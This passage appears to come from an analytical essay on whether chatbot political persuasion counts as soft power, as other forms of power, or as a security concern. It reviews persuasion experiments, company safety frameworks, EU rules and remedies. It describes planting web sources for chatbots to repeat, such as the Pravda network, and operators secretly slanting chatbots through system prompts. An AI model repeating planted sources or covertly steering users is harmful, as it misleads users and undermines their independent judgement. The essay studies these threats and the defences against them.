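The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall the model's name and country afterwards, so the remaining participants had noticed the label. Before the conversation, they rated the "Chinese" model 0.26 standard deviations lower on good intentions and integrity, though they thought it just as competent. Its arguments still persuaded them despite this lower trust.

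The study was large enough to rule out a difference between the two groups of about five points, or half the average shift of 10.4 points, but not a smaller one. Some of that shift may be the usual drift of strong opinions towards the middle, but the drift should have affected both groups alike.

A label might matter more in a conversation about Taiwan, or if people had past experience of the company. Neither topic here set American interests against Chinese ones, and both companies were fictional. Liu and colleagues cite another experiment in which people were less persuaded by a model they thought was politically biased. They suggest that Americans may react more strongly to domestic political opponents than to a foreign rival.

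Within those limits, the result counts against calling this kind of persuasion soft power. The chatbot changed people's minds about equally well whether they thought it came from the US or from a country whose model they trusted less. A Chinese company that wanted that change would have had real influence, but attraction to China would not explain it.

Attraction could still matter earlier, when people decide which chatbot to use. Liu and colleagues assigned each person a chatbot, so their experiment couldn't detect this. Someone who distrusts the motives of Chinese companies may never install a Chinese app, even if it would have persuaded them. In that case, soft power would affect which chatbots people use more than whether they accept what those chatbots say.

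The appeal of a product differs from the appeal of a country. In *The Future of American Soft Power*, one of his last columns, Nye warned that President Trump was destroying trust in the US that would be hard to restore. Yet OpenAI's audience has roughly tripled since early 2025. People may have found ChatGPT useful, as they might a German car, without thinking about the country behind it. In that case, OpenAI could have soft power of its own, but only if users' attraction to the company or product helped OpenAI get an outcome it wanted.

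### Setting the agenda and shaping preferences

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes describes power in a way that doesn't depend on attraction. He distinguishes three dimensions: winning an open dispute, keeping an issue from coming up for a decision, and shaping what others want and believe so that no dispute arises. For example, a company that wants to keep a polluting factory could outvote the residents, keep pollution off the council's agenda, or lead people to think that dirty air is a normal part of having jobs.

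Nye also counts agenda-setting and shaping preferences as soft power. But Lukes's account covers people who never learn that anyone has influenced them, and it applies when the influence goes against their interests, so it better describes a chatbot that leaves something out. If chatbots give two hundred residents the same three arguments about a street closure, the council may never hear other arguments. Six chatbots tend to favour existing policies, which could likewise stop people from asking for a change that would help them.

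It is hard to know what people would have wanted without the influence. Lukes's account requires some idea of people's real interests, and observers may mistake their own opinions for other people's interests. Deliberative polls offer a partial solution, since they show what a similar group wants after hearing several sides. If people wanted a new policy after a balanced discussion but not after consulting a chatbot, that would be some evidence that the chatbot had influenced them against their interests.

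Baumann and Cramer distinguish preferences from goals. Someone who likes to walk in dry weather and read in wet weather will change their goal from walking to reading when they hear that it's going to rain, but their preferences stay the same. A chatbot that persuades people with facts may often work the same way. If it tells them that a policy costs less than they thought, they may support the policy because they already wanted to save money. Most persuasion experiments measure support for a policy, so they can't show whether a chatbot has changed people's underlying preferences.

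### An instrument in someone's hands

Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, pay more attention to the companies that own the models. They point out that a chatbot also prompts its users, by suggesting words, options and next steps. They argue that this gives powerful organisations a new way to control people, and that the control grows as companies put language models between users and everything else they do online.

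The best argument for this view is that companies have the means and a motive to influence users. They choose the training, write the system prompt and can change either for millions of people. They can also make money from influence. Chaudhary and Penn note that when Microsoft added a language model to its Bing search engine in 2023, it promised "new value for advertisers". An advertiser could pay for a recommendation that appears when a user mentions a sore back, and the user might take it for ordinary advice.

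Chaudhary and Penn also expect companies to simulate people with language models to test which words will work before trying them on real users. Their main example of strategic persuasion is Cicero, Meta's AI system for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray one another. Cicero combined a language model with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and played at a human level.

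Their argument is mostly about what companies could do. The game Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a system that negotiates well in it may not be able to steer an electorate. In the field experiment on stealth persuasion, eight weeks of hidden instructions had very little effect on opinion. A company may also want something limited, such as more subscriptions. If it makes a chatbot more agreeable to keep customers, and this changes their politics, the company has used its power over the product without seeking the political result.

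Chaudhary and Penn's account works best when a company has a clear stake in the answer. If a chatbot became more favourable to data centres after its owner applied to build one, the owner's interests could plausibly explain the change. If chatbots from companies with no such plans shifted in the same way, that would suggest another cause.

### Influence that no one holds

Some of chatbots' influence may not count as anyone's power. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Baumann and Cramer quote, defined power as "the production of intended effects". A slant that a chatbot picks up by accident from its training text is not power by that definition, however many people it affects.

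Baumann and Cramer also warn against treating every effect on another person as power. If you ask someone the time and they tell you, you have got them to say something they otherwise wouldn't have, but you don't have power over them. Similarly, a chatbot's answer can change a decision without anyone having power over the person deciding.

Several of the effects described earlier fit this account. Five of six models gave Arizona voters an old deadline at least once, which probably no company wanted. Rival developers also probably did not agree to make their chatbots favour existing policies. Shared training text and similar methods explain such patterns more simply than a common plan would.

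The lack of intention doesn't make the effects harmless or excuse the company. A factory owner who unintentionally pollutes a river still has to clean it up. An accidental slant also becomes deliberate if a company discovers that its chatbot favours a party, could easily correct this, and leaves it alone because it likes the result.

### Facts that would decide between the descriptions

The same change of opinion could fit any of these descriptions, so a persuasion experiment alone can't show which one is right. Researchers also need to know where the slant came from, who wanted it and whether people's feelings about the source affected their response.

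| Description | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft power | People use or believe the chatbot less when they come to dislike the country or company behind it | Use and persuasion stay the same whoever they think is behind it |
| Power over agendas and preferences (Lukes) | People choose differently, and are glad they did, once they see what the chatbot left out | Seeing the missing options changes nothing |
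| Instrument of power (Chaudhary and Penn) | Company records show that staff chose the slant for its effect on users | The company corrects the slant when it finds out, even at a cost to itself |
| Influence that no one holds | Rival companies' models share the slant, and it can be traced to common training text | Someone who benefits knew about the slant and chose to keep it |

Outsiders can collect some of this evidence. They can repeat the experiment by Liu and colleagues with real companies and let people choose their own chatbot. They can also show people the options that a chatbot left out and see whether this changes their minds. Evidence of intention is harder to get, because it is mostly in training records and internal messages that only the chatbot companies hold.

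More than one description can be true of the same chatbot. Soft power might explain why someone who admires American technology chooses an American chatbot, but it doesn't describe the influence of Chinese newspapers on the chatbot's answer about China. The right description can also change over time. The Chinese government wrote its newspaper scripts for human readers, but if it began to publish articles to change chatbots' answers, the chatbots would become its instruments, even though foreign companies own them.

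## Whether it should count as a security concern

If a government or company can use chatbots to influence people, those people may want protection. Some researchers treat that protection as a matter of security. This means claiming that an asset is worth protecting, that something threatens it, that a weakness lets the threat do harm, and that protecting the asset deserves priority and perhaps special measures. For a hospital, patient records are an asset, a thief is a threat and a shared password is a weakness. Giving the records priority may mean spending money on computer security instead of beds, and special measures may include monitoring staff.

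In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that calling something a security threat is itself a political act, because it asks people to accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. So showing that chatbots' influence can do harm isn't enough to make it a security concern. Air pollution, for example, does a great deal of harm, and most countries handle it through ordinary law.

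### Epistemic security

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is the main attempt to apply the idea to beliefs. It defines epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge worked on the report with the Alan Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory, using workshops on imaginary crises.

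Under this definition, the asset is a set of processes, such as journalism and scientific review, not any particular belief. A society can be epistemically secure even when many of its members are wrong about something, as long as it can find and correct the mistake. A chatbot that changes many people's minds therefore isn't automatically a threat.

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that epistemic security should be a priority because the growing risks societies face require more of it. For example, a town can spend years arguing about a bypass, but it has to decide quickly whether to evacuate. The argument does not assume that public information is getting worse. It is hard to test because researchers would have to measure both how much epistemic security a society has and how much it needs.

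Her later report, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), defines epistemic security as a society's collective ability to produce and use reliable, trustworthy information. According to Tech Policy Press, the systems to protect include journalism, research, digital platforms and messaging apps. Such a broad definition helps people notice connections, but it is of little use to a government deciding what to protect first.

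Before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that AI could make persuasion much more effective long before it could do most human work. If rival groups all used such tools, people could become more firmly attached to their ideologies, and society could gradually lose its ability to reason about other dangers. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes argued that persuasion may be relatively easy to train, because a developer can measure whether someone clicked, paid or changed an answer much more easily than whether they became wiser.

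The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support Barnes's point about training, since post-training and using a model to pick the most persuasive draft both increased persuasion. They don't show that collective reasoning gets worse. That would require persuasion to reach people repeatedly and leave them less able to correct mistakes, and no experiment has measured its effect on that ability.

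### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

AI companies have had to decide whether persuasion belongs with the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI included it in 2023 in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks. The highest risk level was for any model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

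The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The company now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The table compares the evidence on persuasion with the five criteria a risk must meet to be tracked.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the AI's ability to severe harm | Possible, for example if a campaign turned millions against a vaccine during an epidemic |
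| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Tests measure changes of opinion well, but not the harm to a society |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A manipulated election would not qualify unless it led to losses of this kind |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker with the tools of 2021 | Propaganda is old, but cheap conversations with millions of people are new |
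| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Usually slow, and sometimes reversible at the next election |

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also supports standards for recording where digital content came from. These records can help people recognise fake photographs, but they do little about slanted answers when people already know they are using a chatbot.

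One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. In the same article, an anonymous safety researcher defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a risk such as chemical weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society also has to respond but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

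Mowshowitz's stronger objection was that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category". OpenAI created these categories partly for abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, so the difficulty of testing persuasion is a reason to include it. OpenAI could still reply that a research category must have the potential to contribute to severe harm, as the company defines it, and that persuasion has too little.

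### Google's threshold

Google, by contrast, announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025, a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this level but calls it exploratory. To reach it, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale.

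Google requires a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before it publicly releases a model that reaches its threshold for manipulation. But it recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because the harm would develop more slowly than in other areas and society could defend itself. In April, Google introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These apply to weapons of mass destruction and to models that might escape human control, but not to manipulation.

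*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the lower thresholds but finds little accountability to outsiders. Google may consult them but doesn't specify when or what it will show them.

A threshold of this kind is better at catching an unusually manipulative model than a popular one with a slight lean. A slight lean doesn't change anyone's beliefs substantially, even when it is enough to decide a close vote. To catch that lean, a company would have to consider how many people use the model and what they ask, as well as what the model can do.

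### What European rules cover

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the ability of a person or group to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

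A companion chatbot that invented an emergency to get a lonely user's savings would probably break these rules. A chatbot that gave three true arguments for a higher minimum wage and none against it probably would not, because a regulator would struggle to prove deception or significant harm.

The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do must assess four risks from their most powerful models, including harmful manipulation. This includes strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and the code lists persuasion as one method.

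European law has therefore made OpenAI address the subject again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks, and it has set out tiers of danger only for those, with three tiers for each.

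OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release instead of testing for it beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations, which are easier to recognise from many accounts' requests than from one account's. But OpenAI does the monitoring itself, so the monitoring offers little protection if the influence comes from OpenAI.

### Three cases

Whether this influence counts as a security concern depends on its cause. An outsider may plant material for chatbots to repeat, an operator may instruct its own chatbot to favour a side, or a chatbot may develop a slant that nobody intended.

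| | Planted sources | Operator's instruction | Unintended drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Reliable answers | Users' ability to judge a question for themselves | Variety and accuracy of public knowledge |
| Threat | Someone outside the company | The company, or someone who controls it | No one |
| Weakness | Subjects with few reliable pages | Instructions and training that users cannot see | Shared training text, sources and methods |
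| Who can fix it | The company, with help from publishers | Regulators, auditors and rival companies | Developers, publishers and users |

#### Planted sources

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they exist mainly to get into the text that chatbots learn from or search. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. When Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They thought a shortage of reliable coverage explained these references better than successful manipulation did.

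The two tests used different questions, so neither figure is a general rate. But the explanation by Alyukov and colleagues implies that planting is most likely to work on subjects with little existing coverage. If a chatbot reads ten pages before it answers, someone who publishes eight pages about an obscure local scandal could supply most of its material, whereas eight more pages about vaccine safety would hardly matter because so much has already been published on it.

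American politicians have started to use the same weakness openly. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times story syndicated in The Straits Times, describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots gave only basic facts about him and left out his focus on small businesses. After he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, their answers connected his personal history to his policies.

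Other efforts are larger. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION CAMPAIGNS*, Reuters saw a proposed plan for Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, to produce hundreds of pieces of policy material. But the methods are still crude. Pat Dennis, who runs the liberal group American Bridge 21st Century, told NOTUS that nobody had yet worked out a standard approach.

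Lloyd openly described himself on his web page, so it was no more an attack than a leaflet would have been. The security label fits when publishers hide who they are or make things up, because an adversary is then exploiting a weakness to damage an asset. But counts of false answers don't measure how many people read or believed them.

#### An operator's instruction

An operator can slant its chatbot directly through the system prompt or post-training, without having to plant anything. In security terms this is an insider threat, because the operator misuses access it already has. The change to Grok's instructions about South Africa showed how easily one person can slant a chatbot this way.

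Company safety frameworks are poorly suited to this case. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to counter malicious users and models that act against their instructions. Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", and considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. Such controls can stop a rogue employee, but not a chief executive who orders a change to the chatbot or a government that demands one.

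A secret political instruction fits the security label reasonably well, although the public would need protection from the company instead of relying on it. How dangerous such an instruction would be is less clear. In the eight-week field experiment, a hidden instruction had very little effect, but the experiment did not test slanted answers to direct questions.

#### Unintended drift

Some slants come from many separate decisions that are each reasonable. Run for Something, an American group that supports young progressive candidates, studied which sources chatbots use. Stocktonia reported that popular chatbots often left out paywalled publications and news companies that had sued AI developers. They also cited Facebook and Instagram far less than Reddit and LinkedIn.

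A newspaper has good reason to stop AI companies from copying its work. But if the most careful newspapers all block copying, chatbots may depend more on whoever publishes for free, including propagandists. This unintended shift in sources can make it easier to plant propaganda in chatbots' answers.

The soft influence of chatbots involves an asset and a weakness but no adversary. Engineers usually call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against attackers "security". A city guards its reservoir against poisoners but treats replacing old pipes as routine maintenance, even though bad pipes can make more people ill. The broad definitions of epistemic security do cover drift. But special measures such as surveillance, secrecy or emergency powers would have no one to act against, so calling drift a security concern would add little except urgency.

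### The case for the security label

The best argument for treating chatbots' influence as a security concern is that a few companies' chatbots answer questions for a large part of the world, and one change can reach all of a company's users within hours. A slanted newspaper reaches only its own readers, who can easily find other papers. Brookings adds that people are less likely to click on links when a search gives them an AI-generated summary, so they may not come across sources that would contradict it.

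Slow harm may also be difficult to reverse. A country usually discovers a bad policy because journalists investigate it, researchers study it and opponents complain. If they all rely on systems with the same blind spot, the country may become less able to notice the mistake. By the time anyone could measure the loss, people might have forgotten the alternatives, as in the models of knowledge collapse and lock-in. This weakens one of OpenAI's likely reasons for dropping persuasion, because the company's fifth criterion includes slow harm that cannot be repaired.

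But collapse is only a possibility, since those models produce it only under particular assumptions. People could have made the same argument about television, which reached most homes through a few channels. The argument supports spending money on measurement and keeping alternatives available, since little is lost if the fear proves wrong. It gives much weaker support to restrictions on what people or chatbots may say.

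### The case against it

The measured effects are small in ordinary use. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots are persuasive in experiments but thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, because people outside a laboratory can ignore a message. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also doubts that AI's advantage over professionals carries over to the world outside the lab, though he warns that AI's persuasive abilities are surprisingly difficult to assess.

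The 2026 midterm elections gave campaigns a chance to use these abilities. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign that the campaigns succeeded. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every 1,000 people targeted.

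Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and polls, and an advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement. His evidence on foreign operations is more direct. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, but the report could include only operations OpenAI had caught.

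But a voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure is already paying attention. So Simon's argument is a good reason to worry less about AI canvassers, but a weaker reason to ignore slants in popular chatbots.

Alarm about chatbots can also do harm. In another article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more about trust. If people come to think that politicians use AI to interfere with elections, they may stop accepting the results, even if such interference is rare. A government that called chatbots a threat to national security could encourage that belief without making any election safer.

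The most serious objection is that governments could use the security label to police opinion. In March 2022, a week after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread what the state considered false information about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years. Democracies have stronger courts and a freer press, but their governments also have an interest in which claims people believe. In a dissertation on the use of state power against information threats, Buzzell (2023) calls for ethical study of how democracies in particular use that power.

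A rule can reduce this danger by targeting conduct instead of opinions. Regulators do not need to decide who is right about immigration to establish whether a company hid a political instruction or whether one organisation secretly ran fifty websites. A ban on "harmful narratives" would require them to make that judgement. The security label is therefore easiest to defend for concealed planting and secret instructions, which are conduct that a rule can prohibit. It is hardest to defend for drift, because officials could act only on the content of the answers.

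### Matching remedies to cases

Companies could counter planted sources by having chatbots show which pages an answer depends on and count fifty copies of an article as one source. Public bodies can fill the information gaps that people who plant sources exploit. For example, an election office that publishes its current deadlines on a clear, free page makes it harder for an outdated or false page to supply the answer.

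Disclosure is more useful against an operator. Companies can publish their system prompts, as xAI promised to do after the Grok incident, and declare when they have a financial interest in an answer. But a published prompt doesn't reveal a slant introduced in post-training, so outsiders also need to audit the answers repeatedly. Election law could set rules for election periods, when a secret instruction would do the most damage. Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* considers how to regulate chatbots under the Canada Elections Act. A general notice that a chatbot may try to persuade users would probably help less, since participants in the persuasion experiments knew this and changed their minds anyway.

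Competition limits what one operator can do. If a third of voters use a chatbot that moves them 3 points towards a party, and everyone else uses chatbots without a slant, average opinion moves by 1 point. Users who discover the slant can also switch. But if all the chatbots share the slant, average opinion moves by 3 points and switching makes no difference. More companies would reduce this shift only if they trained their models differently or used different sources.

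To counter drift, developers could have chatbots give several distinct answers by default when a question has no single correct one. They could also pay careful publications for access to their articles and use them to inform the answers. Auditors can compare many chatbots to find shared slants, which no company would discover by testing only its own chatbot.

Forming a judgement before consulting a chatbot works in all three cases, because nobody needs to know where a slant came from. A council could ask its members to write down their views and reasons before anyone opens a chatbot, then compare these with the chatbot's answers. This takes time that many users want to save. The New Republic mentions a man in Baltimore who once spent about 20 hours researching a ballot and needed only an hour with Claude. He could keep most of that saving if he spent five minutes writing down what he wanted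 from each office, then checked whether the chatbot's summaries had covered it.
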